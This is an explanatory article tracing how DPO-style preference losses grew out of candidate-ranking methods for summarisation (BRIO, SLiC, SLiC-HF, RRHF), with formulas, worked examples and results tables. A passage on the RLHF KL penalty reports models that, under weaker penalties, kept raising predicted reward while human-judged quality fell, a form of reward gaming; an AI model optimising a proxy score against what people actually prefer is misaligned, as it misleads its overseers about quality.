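# What DPO and other direct preference losses took from candidate calibration, and what they changed

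## Sequence probabilities, ranked candidates and preference data

A language model first learns to continue text, and its developers then train it further to produce text that people prefer. Much of this later training uses pairs of outputs for the same input, where a person or a program has judged one output better. Training makes the better output more probable relative to the other. A direct preference loss does this without reinforcement learning, using a single formula that takes in the probabilities the model gives to the two outputs. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known of these losses, DPO.

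Methods similar to DPO already existed in research on summarisation and related tasks. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *BRIO*, and Zhao, Khalman and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrating Sequence Likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation*, started with models that could already do the task. They generated several candidate outputs for each input and, without asking people to compare them, scored each one by its similarity to a human-written text. They then trained the model to give higher probability to the candidates with higher scores.

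Zhao and colleagues named their method sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC), using "calibration" in a different sense from the statistical one. In statistics, a model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 70% of the predictions it makes with 70% confidence are right. Calibration of candidates, the only sense that matters for preference losses, means that better outputs get higher probability than worse ones, whatever the actual probabilities are. A model can be calibrated in the statistical sense without ranking outputs well. One that spread its probability evenly over the whole vocabulary at every step would, as Liu and colleagues observe, be perfectly calibrated in that sense, but its output would be useless.

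"Reference" is also ambiguous. A reference text is the human-written target in a dataset, such as the summary a newspaper printed with its article. A reference model is a frozen copy of the language model, usually taken before preference training, whose probabilities serve as a baseline.

### The probability of a whole output

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, given the input $x$ and the tokens so far. The probability of a whole output $y$ is the product of these step probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum:

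$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{t} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

An output of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.09, or a log-probability of about −2.41. Further tokens can only lower it. A 60-token summary in which every token had a probability of 0.8 would have a probability of about one in 650,000. A sequence probability therefore means little alone, but it is useful for comparing outputs for the same input, preferably of similar length.

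Maximum-likelihood training is the standard way to teach a model a task. The dataset pairs each input $x$ with a reference text $y^*$, and training minimises $-\log P(y^* \mid x)$ over the pairs. A model trained this way on examples of the task is called an SFT model, short for "supervised fine-tuning".

Only $y^*$ appears in that formula. Suppose the reference text for an article is "Police arrest two men in Leeds", and the model has produced "Officers in Leeds detain two suspects" and "Police arrest two women in Leeds". The first is right and the second is wrong, but the loss has no term that compares them, so two models with the same loss can rank them in opposite ways. Training may even make the wrong one more likely, because it raises the probability of the opening "Police arrest two", which the wrong one shares with the reference. Liu and colleagues consider the limit of zero loss,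 where a model would put all its probability on the reference text and give a good paraphrase the same zero probability as gibberish.

Real models stay far from that limit, and they generalise, so they tend to give plausible text more probability than gibberish. Their finer ordering of outputs is less reliable, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to the data. If each input came with many target texts, their relative frequencies would show the model how much probability each kind of output should get. Most datasets have only one target per input, so the order among all other outputs depends on generalisation alone. The loss also doesn't distinguish serious errors from trivial ones, since inventing a fact and choosing a different synonym both count as departures from the target. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI had already made this complaint in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*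 (2020).

Training also differs from use, a mismatch researchers call exposure bias. In training, the model predicts each token after a correct, human-written beginning, but when it generates, it continues from its own text, including any mistakes. Every candidate is generated this way, so the model has to score a kind of text that its training didn't cover.

### Producing candidates and scoring them

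The number of possible outputs grows exponentially with length, so nobody can list them all and pick the best. Beam search is the usual shortcut. It keeps a fixed number of partial outputs (the beam width), extends each by every possible token, ranks all the extensions by log-probability, and keeps only the top few. *Diverse Beam Search* (Vijayakumar, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) points out that most of the surviving outputs share one high-probability beginning, so the final list consists of near-duplicates. This mostly just wastes computation when only one output is needed, but it makes the list a poor source of candidates for ranking because they differ so little.

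Their remedy divides the beams into groups. The first group runs an ordinary beam search. Each later group does the same with a penalty, for example on tokens that earlier groups already picked at that step. A weight sets how much this diversity counts relative to probability. Vijayakumar and colleagues found that weights from 0.2 to 0.8 worked for most tasks, while much higher ones produced ungrammatical text.

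Sampling gets variety more simply, by drawing each token at random according to its probability. But the many tokens that are individually very unlikely together have enough probability to derail a text occasionally. Holtzman and colleagues proposed nucleus sampling to fix this in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019). At each step, the method keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to more than a threshold $p$, sets the other probabilities to zero, rescales the remaining ones and draws a token. With $p = 0.9$, a token with probability 0.95 would be the only one kept, whereas hundreds might remain where many continuations are plausible. The choice between searching and sampling depends on the task. *What Do You Get When You Cross Beam Search with Nucleus Sampling?* (2021) assigns beam search to tightly constrained outputs such as translations, and sampling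 to tasks that need creativity. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* reports that in open-ended writing, searching for the most probable text yields bland or repetitive prose, which suggests that probability and quality are different things.

Candidates also need a score, which for summaries is usually ROUGE, a family of measures introduced in *ROUGE* (Lin, 2004) that count the word sequences a candidate shares with a human-written reference summary. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. Papers usually report a score that balances the share of the candidate's words that match the reference against the share of the reference's words that appear in the candidate. In the Leeds example, "Officers in Leeds detain two suspects" shares three of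 its six words with the reference and scores 50 out of 100 on ROUGE-1, while "Police arrest two women in Leeds" shares five and scores 83. ROUGE is quick to compute and often roughly right, but it doesn't measure whether a summary is true.

The complaint about maximum likelihood can be measured once there are candidates and a score. Liu and colleagues tested BART, a widely used summarisation model, on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. For each article they took the best and the worst of BART's own candidates by ROUGE, which averaged 53.99 and 33.48 on ROUGE-1. BART gave the better one higher probability in 54.80% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Noise in ROUGE probably accounts for some of this, but with an average gap of about twenty points, the lower-scoring summary must really have been worse in many pairs.

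In a related result, widening the beam from 4 to 100 lowered BART's ROUGE-1 score from 44.29 to 42.79. A wider beam searches more thoroughly for probable text, so the score should have risen if probability tracked quality. Practitioners had long worked around such failures at generation time, and Zhao and colleagues list several of their methods, such as tuning the beam width by trial, correcting for length and blocking repeated three-word phrases. Both 2022 papers instead tried to correct the probabilities themselves.

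However, ROUGE measures similarity to a reference text, so it cannot show that an output is better than the reference, as Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) point out in *SLiC-HF*. Stiennon and colleagues found that ROUGE agreed with human judges about 57% of the time when both summaries came from SFT models. When both were the better summaries produced by a model trained on human feedback, agreement fell to about 50%, no better than chance.

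### Preference pairs and RLHF

Another option is to ask people to compare outputs. A preference pair consists of two outputs for one input and a label for the better one. Stiennon and colleagues collected 64,832 such comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, written by several models and by the posters themselves. The hired labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Even with careful judges, roughly a quarter of such labels are open to dispute, so every method that learns from pairs has to work with noisy labels.

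A reward model turns the pairs into a score for any output. It is typically an SFT model with an added layer that returns a single number $r(x,y)$. With $y^+$ for the preferred output and $y^-$ for the other, its training loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The formula comes from the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the probability of preferring one output to another is the logistic function $\sigma$ of the difference between their hidden rewards. Equal rewards give each output a 50% chance, while a difference of 1 gives the higher-reward output a 73% chance and a difference of 2 gives it 88%. Adding the same constant to both rewards does not change this probability. Reward models also learn biases that their makers did not intend. When human editors improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model of Stiennon and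 colleagues scored the improved version higher 62.6% of the time, while human judges preferred it 76.4% of the time.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the SFT model to produce outputs with high reward. The model writes an output, the reward model scores it, and proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes the tokens of better-than-expected outputs more probable and those of worse-than-expected outputs less probable, keeping each update small. A separate network, the value model, estimates the expected reward. Judges preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the reference texts 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an SFT model ten times its size. However, Stiennon and colleagues needed about 320 GPU-days of reinforcement learning for their 6.7-billion-parameter model, and Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) note in *RRHF* that PPO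 has to hold four models at once (the one in training, the value model, the reward model and the reference model).

The reference model is there to compute a penalty, based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. This measures how far one probability distribution $P$ has moved from another, $Q$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{y} P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

It is zero when the two are identical. If $Q$ gives two outputs 0.5 each and $P$ gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is about 0.37. With the roles of $P$ and $Q$ exchanged it is about 0.51, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. RLHF takes the model in training as $P$ and the reference model as $Q$, and subtracts the log-ratio from the reward of each output:

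$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The subtracted term, averaged over the model's own outputs, is $\beta$ times the KL divergence, so a larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to its starting point. Maximum-likelihood training also minimises a KL divergence, but in the other direction, with the data as $P$ and the model as $Q$.

Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the outputs close to those the reward model was trained on. Their experiment illustrates the second reason. They trained a series of models under progressively weaker penalties and asked people to judge the summaries. The summaries improved at first, then got worse even as the predicted reward kept rising, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference. In his textbook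 *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) reports that most RLHF implementations still use a KL penalty against a reference model.

BRIO (March 2022) and SLiC (September 2022) rank candidate outputs by an automatic score. RRHF (April 2023), SLiC-HF and DPO (both May 2023) learn from human preferences, and came from three groups that wanted a simpler, less resource-intensive alternative to PPO. All five work on the log-probabilities of better and worse outputs for the same input. SLiC-HF extends SLiC, as its name indicates, and Yuan and colleagues credit BRIO for the idea behind RRHF's ranking loss. Rafailov and colleagues instead derived DPO from the RLHF objective, but arrived at a loss of much the same form.

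## Losses that rank candidates by a metric: BRIO and SLiC

BRIO and SLiC both continue training an SFT model on its own candidates, with a loss that pushes the candidates' probabilities into the same order as their similarity to the reference text. The model generates these candidates once, in advance, for the inputs in the training set, so training only needs the log-probabilities of a fixed set of texts. Reinforcement learning takes more work because the model has to keep generating new outputs as it trains. Liu and colleagues trace the idea of learning from pairs of candidates ordered by a metric to Hopkins and May's 2011 work on machine translation.

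### BRIO's loss

For articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and for a smaller set from the New York Times, Liu and colleagues started from BART. For XSum, a collection of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, they used PEGASUS, another pretrained summarisation model. Each model wrote 16 candidates per article by diverse beam search, and ROUGE sorted them from the best, $y_1$, to the worst, $y_{16}$. BRIO doesn't compare the raw log-probabilities of these candidates. It first corrects them for length:

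$$f(y) = \frac{\log P(y \mid x)}{|y|^{\alpha}}$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. With $\alpha = 1$, which amounts to full length normalisation, $f$ is the average log-probability per token. The ranking term then adds up a penalty for every pair of candidates:

$$L_{\text{BRIO}} = \sum_{i} \sum_{j>i} \max\big(0,\; f(y_j) - f(y_i) + (j-i)\,\delta\big)$$

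Each penalty is a hinge loss that falls linearly as the better candidate $y_i$ gains on the worse candidate $y_j$, and is zero once $y_i$ leads by the required margin. The margin is $\delta$ times the difference in rank, so adjacent candidates need a lead of $\delta$, and the best of 16 candidates has to lead the worst by $15\delta$. The loss covers all 120 pairs of the 16 candidates.

Suppose that candidate A, the better one, has 20 tokens and a log-probability of −24, and that candidate B, the worse one, has 10 tokens and a log-probability of −15. B is about 8,000 times as probable as A as a whole sequence, but A scores −1.2 per token and B scores −1.5, so A already leads by 0.3. If the margin $\delta$ is 0.5, the loss is −1.5 + 1.2 + 0.5 = 0.2, and training will widen A's lead a little. The 0.5 is only illustrative; Liu and colleagues set $\delta$ to 0.001 for CNN/DailyMail and 0.1 for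 XSum, and chose a different $\alpha$ for each.

BRIO describes its aim as a change in the target distribution. Maximum likelihood puts all of the target probability on the reference text, while BRIO leaves most of it there and divides the rest among the candidates, giving more to better ones. The ranking term enforces only the order of these shares, not their sizes. A model trained on the ranking term alone can still choose among finished candidates but can no longer write summaries, so the full BRIO loss adds the usual likelihood term on the reference text.

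### SLiC's similarity function and its four losses

Zhao and colleagues changed the score. They wanted to avoid training on the metric that they would report afterwards, so they measured similarity inside the model. As the model processes a text, its decoder (the part that produces the output) computes a vector for each token, which depends on the input and on the preceding tokens. SLiC computes these vectors for the candidate and for the reference text, and compares spans of $n$ tokens. For each span in the candidate it finds the most similar span in the reference text, and the average of these best matches is the precision $P_n$. The same search in the other direction gives the recall $R_n$. The final score combines the two and adds up the results for four span lengths:

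$$s(y, y^*; x) = \sum_{n \in \{1,2,4,8\}} \frac{2\,P_n R_n}{P_n + R_n}$$

SLiC adapts its metric from BERTScore, which matches the tokens of two texts by comparing vectors from a separate language model, BERT. SLiC's version needs no separate model and adds little computation. Unlike ROUGE and BERTScore, it takes the input into account.

Zhao and colleagues then compared four losses, which they chose to answer two questions: whether the size of the difference in similarity matters, and whether comparing a whole list of candidates is better than comparing two at a time. With the input $x$ left out for brevity, and $s(y)$ for the similarity of $y$ to the reference text, the losses are:

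$$
\begin{aligned}
L_{\text{rank}} &= \max\big(0,\; \delta - \log P(y^+) + \log P(y^-)\big) \\
L_{\text{margin}} &= \max\big(0,\; \delta\,[s(y^+) - s(y^-)] - \log P(y^+) + \log P(y^-)\big) \\
L_{\text{list rank}} &= \sum_{i<j} \max\big(0,\; \delta\,(j-i) - \log P(y_i) + \log P(y_j)\big) \\
L_{\text{reward}} &= -\sum_i s(y_i)\, \frac{P(y_i)}{\sum_j P(y_j)}
\end{aligned}
$$

SLiC's rank loss draws two candidates at random and requires the better one's log-probability to exceed the other's by a fixed margin. For A and B, with a margin of 1, the loss is 1 + 24 − 15 = 10. The loss doesn't correct for length, so A has to make up its whole deficit of 9 and then gain a lead of 1. BRIO's score already puts A ahead, so it treats the model's ranking of this pair as correct, while SLiC's loss treats it as wrong.

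In the margin loss, the required lead is proportional to the difference in similarity. If A scored 0.6 and B scored 0.4, A would need a lead of $0.2\delta$, and if B scored only 0.1, A would need $0.5\delta$. The list rank loss is BRIO's loss without the length correction. For a list of two, it is identical to the rank loss.

The expected reward loss has no margin. It rescales the candidates' probabilities to add up to 1 and maximises the average similarity, weighted by those probabilities. If the better candidate is far behind, as A is, making it somewhat more likely hardly changes the loss. Raising A's log-probability by 1 would increase its share of the probability from about 0.01% to only 0.03%, whereas the same step would lower the rank loss by 1.

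SLiC also adds a term that keeps the model close to its fine-tuned state, either BRIO's likelihood term or a KL penalty.

### What ranking did to the models

Liu and colleagues found that BRIO gave the best candidate higher probability than the worst in 79.63% of cases, up from 54.80% for BART. Comparing the best with the worst is the easiest test. They also computed the rank correlation between probability and ROUGE-1 over all 16 candidates, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. The correlation rose from 0.05 for BART to 0.18 for BRIO on each model's own candidates, and from 0.12 to 0.28 on candidates from PEGASUS. BRIO therefore usually gives a good summary higher probability than a bad one, but it still ranks the full set of candidates poorly.

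The summaries' ROUGE-1 scores also rose, from 44.29 to 47.78 on CNN/DailyMail, from 47.46 to 49.07 on XSum and from 55.78 to 57.75 on the New York Times articles. Much of the CNN/DailyMail gain came from choosing better among summaries that BART could already write. When Liu and colleagues used a model trained only on the ranking term to select from BART's candidates, the selected summaries scored 47.28. The same selection gained only 0.2 points on the New York Times articles, so the improvement there came almost entirely from writing different summaries.

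Wider beams, which had lowered BART's scores, raised BRIO's:

| Beam width | BART, ROUGE-1 | BRIO, ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 44.29 | 47.78 |
| 10 | 43.83 | 47.98 |
| 20 | 43.53 | 48.07 |
| 50 | 43.06 | 48.18 |
| 100 | 42.79 | 48.23 |

Increasing BRIO's beams from 4 to 100 improves its score by less than half a point and takes many times the compute, but more beams now raise the score instead of lowering it.

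In one small example, ranking corrected a mistake that maximum likelihood could not. In the CNN/DailyMail test set, 331 of the 11,490 reference texts contain the phrase "click here", left over from a web link. BART had learned the phrase and produced it in 96 of its summaries, but BRIO never did. A likelihood term only trains the model to imitate reference texts, and some of these contained the phrase. Liu and colleagues suggest that candidates with the phrase rarely scored well on ROUGE, so the ranking term lowered their probability.

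SLiC's results are similar and cover more tasks. Zhao and colleagues applied their final recipe, with the rank loss and a margin of 10, to a PEGASUS model with 2 billion parameters. Scores rose on all eight datasets, whose tasks included summarisation, question writing and turning structured data into sentences. The gains varied widely. ROUGE-1 rose from 44.31 to 47.97 on CNN/DailyMail, slightly above what BRIO achieved with a much smaller model, but only from 49.57 to 49.77 on XSum.

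Their calibrated models also depended less on tuning the beam width and blocking repetition at generation time. On RedditTIFU, a set of Reddit posts summarized by the people who wrote them, widening the beam from 1 to 20 lowered the SFT model's ROUGE-1 from 27.78 to 24.10, while the calibrated model stayed at about 30. On the same dataset, calibration reduced the share of outputs with an immediately repeated phrase from 0.90% to 0.12%.

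To see whether the benefit disappears in larger models, Zhao and colleagues trained four sizes from 50 million to 2 billion parameters. With a beam width of 5, the gain in ROUGE-1 on CNN/DailyMail fell from 2.20 points for the smallest model to 1.68 for the largest. The other three datasets show no steady trend. A calibrated model with 200 million parameters scored 46.18 on CNN/DailyMail, while an uncalibrated one ten times its size scored 45.40. These results don't establish whether the benefit persists in later models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

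### Order or size of difference

The comparison of the four losses used the 500-million-parameter model and four summarisation datasets, the fourth being SAMSum, a collection of chat dialogues. Zhao and colleagues tuned the learning rate and the margin separately for each loss. The average gain combines ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L, relative to the SFT model, and the other columns give ROUGE-1:

| Loss | Average gain | CNN/DailyMail | XSum | RedditTIFU | SAMSum |
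|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | 44.74 | 47.23 | 26.84 | 53.67 |
| Rank | 4.27% | 46.73 | 48.11 | 30.34 | 55.19 |
| Margin | 3.63% | 46.11 | 47.62 | 30.84 | 54.58 |
| List rank | 3.49% | 46.62 | 47.93 | 30.87 | 54.56 |
| Expected reward | 3.47% | 46.49 | 47.77 | 30.99 | 54.42 |

The rank loss outperformed the margin loss, and Zhao and colleagues conclude from this that the relative order of candidates matters more than the absolute value of their similarity to the reference text. This is plausible, because a similarity score is a rough measure of quality and probably indicates which of two summaries is better more reliably than how much better it is. A loss that ignores the size of the difference avoids much of that noise. The result also gave no support for comparing whole lists, which takes more memory than comparing pairs.

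But the evidence for this conclusion is weak. The difference of 0.64 percentage points in average gain is about 0.2 ROUGE points, and the rank loss was the best of the four on three datasets but the worst on RedditTIFU. Settings outside the comparison had effects of similar size. The average gain from the expected reward loss ranged from 3.20% to 3.96% across four of the paper's experiments that used the same kind of candidates, similarity function and likelihood term but differed in other ways. It is safer to conclude that all four losses work, and that discarding the size of the difference did no visible harm.

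By contrast, *BRIDO* (Lee, Goka and Ko, 2025) got its best models on both XSum and CNN/DailyMail with a margin proportional to the difference in score. It reused BRIO's loss but scored candidates differently, and it also tried a margin based on rank.

The rank loss uses only the order of the candidates, so the labels can be much cruder than similarity scores. A person's judgment that one summary is better than another is enough, whereas the margin loss and the expected reward loss require a number for each candidate.

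### Better summaries, or closer copies of the reference text?

All the gains so far are gains in ROUGE, and ROUGE also decided the order of BRIO's training candidates. Liu and colleagues saw the obvious objection, that the model might have found weaknesses in the metric instead of writing better summaries. They trained a second version with BERTScore deciding the order, and evaluated both versions on both metrics:

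| Model | ROUGE-1 | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| BART | 44.29 | 27.38 |
| BRIO, candidates ordered by ROUGE | 47.78 | 32.11 |
| BRIO, candidates ordered by BERTScore | 47.53 | 32.59 |

Each version does best on its own metric, but only by a small margin. The version trained on BERTScore gets nearly all of the improvement in ROUGE, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that the gains don't come from exploiting the weaknesses of individual metrics. Zhao and colleagues found similar evidence with SLiC. The average gain in ROUGE was 3.26% when they trained with ROUGE as the score and 3.20% when they used their decoder-state similarity instead.

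These checks rule out a trick that works on only one metric, such as repeating words that ROUGE rewards. But ROUGE, BERTScore and SLiC's similarity function all compare a candidate with the same reference text, so if that text is a poor summary, all three will share the error. In the Leeds example, ROUGE scored the false summary above the correct paraphrase, so BRIO would train the model to prefer the false one. BERTScore would give the paraphrase more credit, but the false summary might well still score higher because it differs from the reference text by a single word.

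Evaluating with a metric that correlates with the one used for selection is a weak safeguard. *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) shows this in machine translation. The researchers had a model write 20 translations of each sentence and used a metric to pick one. When they picked with COMET, a neural metric, the average COMET score for English-to-Chinese translation rose from 87.22 to 88.38, while chrF, which counts shared character sequences, fell from 43.23 to 39.75. Picking with BLEURT, another neural metric, also made COMET scores too high relative to chrF. Pombal and colleagues say preference training can cause the same problem, but their experiments cover only the selection of outputs and of training data, and they expect the distortion to be smaller when a metric acts through training.

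A better check is to ask people who haven't seen the reference text. BRIO's first author co-led a study that did this, *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (Liu, Fabbri and colleagues, 2022). Annotators judged summaries of 100 CNN/DailyMail articles in four ways. In the strictest, the researchers split each reference text into single facts, and the annotators marked which of these a summary contained. In the other three, annotators rated each summary from 1 to 5.

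| What the annotators judged | BART | BRIO |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the reference text's facts in the summary | 0.367 | 0.429 |
| Similarity to the reference text | 2.93 | 3.07 |
| Coverage of the article's important content, without the reference text | 3.52 | 3.49 |
| The summary alone, without the article | 3.58 | 3.51 |

BRIO's summaries contain more of the facts in the reference text than BART's do, which changes in wording alone would not achieve. When annotators judged the summaries against the article instead, BRIO had no advantage. It scored 0.03 lower than BART, but this difference means little because the ratings were noisy and tended to favour longer summaries, and BRIO's were about three words shorter. Still, there is no sign of the improvement that a 3.5-point rise in ROUGE would suggest. The reference texts, rated in the same way, scored 2.94, the lowest in the comparison.

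Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022), in *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, compared BRIO with two models that take written instructions, GPT-3 and the smaller T0. A majority of annotators chose GPT-3's summary as the best for 58% of 100 recent CNN articles and BRIO's for 36%, with ties allowed. For 100 BBC articles, the figures were 57% and 20%. Yet on samples from the standard test sets for both news sources, BRIO scored higher than GPT-3 on every metric that uses a reference text, including ROUGE and BERTScore. On XSum, BRIO's ROUGE-1 score was 49.66 and GPT-3's was 28.78. GPT-3 was a far larger model with different training, so the comparison doesn't show whether the ranking loss improved BART. It does show that two metrics can both score a model well above another whose summaries readers prefer.

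The reference texts are unreliable because the datasets' compilers took them from highlights or opening sentences on news sites. Journalists had written these to accompany the article, so they often contain information that the article lacks. Lee and colleagues measured the consequences with QAFactEval, a program that generates questions from a summary and checks whether the article gives the same answers. On one of its scales, which runs to 100, BART's summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles scored 80.6, BRIO's 65.9 and the reference texts 48.6. BRIO's score falls between those of BART, its starting point, and the reference texts, its target, as one would expect if training had moved it towards unreliable texts.

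That explanation is probably incomplete. QAFactEval favours summaries that copy from the article, and BRIO copies less than BART. Liu and colleagues found that 24% of BRIO's two-word sequences do not occur in the article, compared with 9% of BART's. When Lee and colleagues had GPT-4 rate factual consistency from 1 to 5 instead, BRIO scored marginally higher, at 4.45 to 4.42.

The ranking loss accepts any ordering of the candidates, so it causes neither problem. Lee and colleagues kept the loss and scored each candidate mainly by its ROUGE similarity to the other candidates, because they expected different outputs to agree on true statements more often than on invented ones. The best version also gave the reference text some weight. GPT-4's consistency rating rose to 4.62 on CNN/DailyMail, while ROUGE-1 against the reference text was about a point lower than BRIO's. Lee and colleagues did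 not ask people to judge the results.

Liu, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *On Learning to Summarize with Large Language Models as References*, replaced both the reference texts and the metric. They argue that poor reference texts limit the quality of any model trained to match them. So they had GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 write new ones, trained BART on these, and then had the same large models rank eight of BART's candidates for BRIO's loss. A few hundred articles were enough for the ranking stage. Human experts judged the best resulting BART model at least as good as GPT-3.5 in 50% of cases, compared with 4% for BART trained on the original reference texts.

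However, the results still depended on the judge. GPT-3.5 ranked summaries from BART models trained with BRIO's loss above its own, including those from a model trained on GPT-4's rankings. GPT-4 ranked GPT-3.5's summaries above that model's. Human experts also found shortcomings in the small BART models that the automatic judges had missed.

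## Replacing the metric with human preferences: SLiC-HF and RRHF

SLiC's rank loss requires only a ranking of two candidates, and its formula stays the same however they are ranked. In 2023, SLiC-HF and RRHF replaced similarity to a reference text with human preferences, and each kept the loss of an earlier method almost unchanged.

### The two losses and their predecessors

Five of SLiC-HF's six authors had worked on SLiC. They took over its rank loss and its likelihood term:

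$$
\begin{aligned}
L_{\text{SLiC}} &= \max\big(0,\; \delta - \log P(y^+) + \log P(y^-)\big) - \lambda \log P(y^*) \\
L_{\text{SLiC-HF}} &= \max\big(0,\; \delta - \log P(y^+) + \log P(y^-)\big) - \lambda \log P(y^{\circ})
\end{aligned}
$$

In SLiC, $y^+$ is the candidate that is more similar to the reference text $y^*$. In SLiC-HF, it is the output that a person preferred, or that a model trained on people's preferences ranked higher. The target of the likelihood term, $y^{\circ}$, can be the reference text or the model's own best-ranked candidate. Zhao and colleagues found that the choice made little difference, so the calibration stage doesn't need reference texts.

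RRHF simplifies BRIO. With the responses ordered from the best, $y_1$, to the worst, and with $f$ again standing for the length-corrected log-probability, the full losses are:

$$
\begin{aligned}
L_{\text{BRIO}} &= \sum_{i<j} \max\big(0,\; f(y_j) - f(y_i) + (j-i)\,\delta\big) - \lambda \log P(y^*) \\
L_{\text{RRHF}} &= \sum_{i<j} \max\big(0,\; f(y_j) - f(y_i)\big) - \log P(y_1)
\end{aligned}
$$

Yuan and colleagues dropped the margin because they got good results without it and tuning it took time. They fixed the length correction at the average per token and applied the likelihood term to the best response instead of a reference text. They also gave the ranking and likelihood terms equal weight. BRIO's best model on CNN/DailyMail had weighted the ranking term 100 times as heavily, but ranking weights of 10 and 100 made RRHF worse in preliminary experiments.

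Suppose people prefer candidate A (20 tokens, log-probability −24) to candidate B (10 tokens, log-probability −15). SLiC-HF uses a margin of 1, so its ranking term is 10, as in SLiC. RRHF compares log-probabilities per token, which are −1.2 for A and −1.5 for B. A is already ahead, so the ranking term is zero and only the likelihood term makes A more probable. BRIO's margin still left a small loss for this pair. If people preferred B, RRHF's ranking term would be 0.3 and SLiC-HF's would be zero. The same label can therefore produce a ranking loss in one method and none in the other, but this difference already existed between BRIO and SLiC.

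### What a preference can express

A similarity score penalises a candidate for differing from the reference text, even when the candidate is better. A person who compares summaries with the article can rank the better candidate above the reference. In the Leeds example, that person would also choose the correct paraphrase over the false summary with the higher ROUGE score.

Stiennon and colleagues had compared ROUGE with their reward models by generating several summaries per post, keeping the one that scored highest on each measure, and asking people to judge it. As the number of summaries grew, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level with ROUGE than with the reward models. On summaries from their model trained on human feedback, the reward models agreed with people 62% of the time, while ROUGE agreed with them no more often than chance.

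A preference also doesn't show how much better one output is, or whether either output is good. SLiC's experiments had suggested that a ranking loss doesn't need the size of the difference. The number of labels needed is a more practical problem, because people cannot compare all the candidates that each new model generates.

### Reward models and ranking models

Zhao and colleagues generated about 800,000 candidate summaries of Reddit posts for SLiC-HF. Stiennon and colleagues had collected about 65,000 human comparisons, but only of summaries from other sources. Zhao and colleagues therefore trained T5, a pretrained text-to-text model, on those comparisons and used it to label the new candidates. They tried two versions of this labeling model, each with 11 billion parameters.

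The first, a pointwise reward model, reads a post with one summary and outputs "Good" or "Bad". The score is the probability of "Good". In the training data, the preferred summary in each pair is labeled "Good" and the other "Bad". This conversion is crude, because the weaker of two excellent summaries is labeled "Bad" and the stronger of two poor ones is labeled "Good".

The pairwise ranking model takes a post and two summaries and outputs "A" or "B". It gives no scores, so Zhao and colleagues ranked the candidates in a knockout tournament. With eight candidates this takes seven comparisons, and every comparison yields a preference pair for training.

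The ranking model matched the human choice in 73.23% of validation pairs and the reward model in 71.34%. Zhao and colleagues had expected the ranking model to do better because people had judged the summaries by comparing them, and turning comparisons into separate scores adds noise. A loss that uses only the order doesn't need the scores. However, the advantage is small, and a pairwise model can be inconsistent, ranking A above B, B above C and C above A, which is impossible with scores. Neither model could have done much better on these labels, because the researchers who ran the original study agreed with one another only 73% of the time.

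### SLiC-HF on Reddit posts

A much smaller T5 model, with 770 million parameters, generated eight candidate summaries per post. Zhao and colleagues measured progress mainly by the ranker win rate, the share of a model's summaries that the 11-billion-parameter ranking model placed above the reference text.

| Training after the SFT stage | ROUGE-1 | Ranker win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.10 | 44.96% |
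| Fine-tuning on the preferred summaries in the human data | 33.02 | 51.65% |
| Fine-tuning on the best of eight candidates, chosen by the ranking model | 35.39 | 65.43% |
| SLiC-HF, labels from the reward model | 33.87 | 82.42% |
| SLiC-HF, labels from the ranking model | 34.49 | 86.21% |

Fine-tuning on the best candidates produced about half of the gain, and comparing them with worse candidates produced the rest. ROUGE-1 fell slightly under SLiC-HF, which would have been a failure by the standards of BRIO and SLiC. Zhao and colleagues expected the drop because the method no longer rewards similarity to the reference text.

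The win rates probably exaggerate the improvement, because the ranking model that supplied the labels in the last row also scored the results. A model that had only learned the ranking model's biases would score well too. This makes the four-point advantage over labels from the reward model hard to interpret.

Human judgments confirm the improvement. Raters compared the reference text with summaries from three models for each of 100 posts. Most raters chose SLiC-HF's summary as the best for 73% of the posts, the reference text for 13%, and the summaries from the SFT model and the model fine-tuned on the best candidates for 5% each. On a scale from 1 to 5, SLiC-HF's summaries averaged 3.82 and the reference texts 3.17.

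The comparison with PPO is less clear. Raters preferred SLiC-HF's summaries to those of Stiennon and colleagues' PPO model, which has about 6 billion parameters, by 66% to 34%. That is a strong result for such a small model, though its training used an 11-billion-parameter ranker. With labels from the reward model, the margin was 56% to 44% and not statistically significant. The SFT models from which the two methods started had also differed by 56% to 44%, so this is no evidence that SLiC-HF improved its model more than PPO did. SLiC-HF's summaries were also about four words longer, and at equal length the two methods did similarly well.

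Matching PPO would still be a useful result, because SLiC-HF needs far fewer computing resources. One frozen model can generate all the candidates in parallel, and training needs only a quarter of the memory that PPO uses for model weights.

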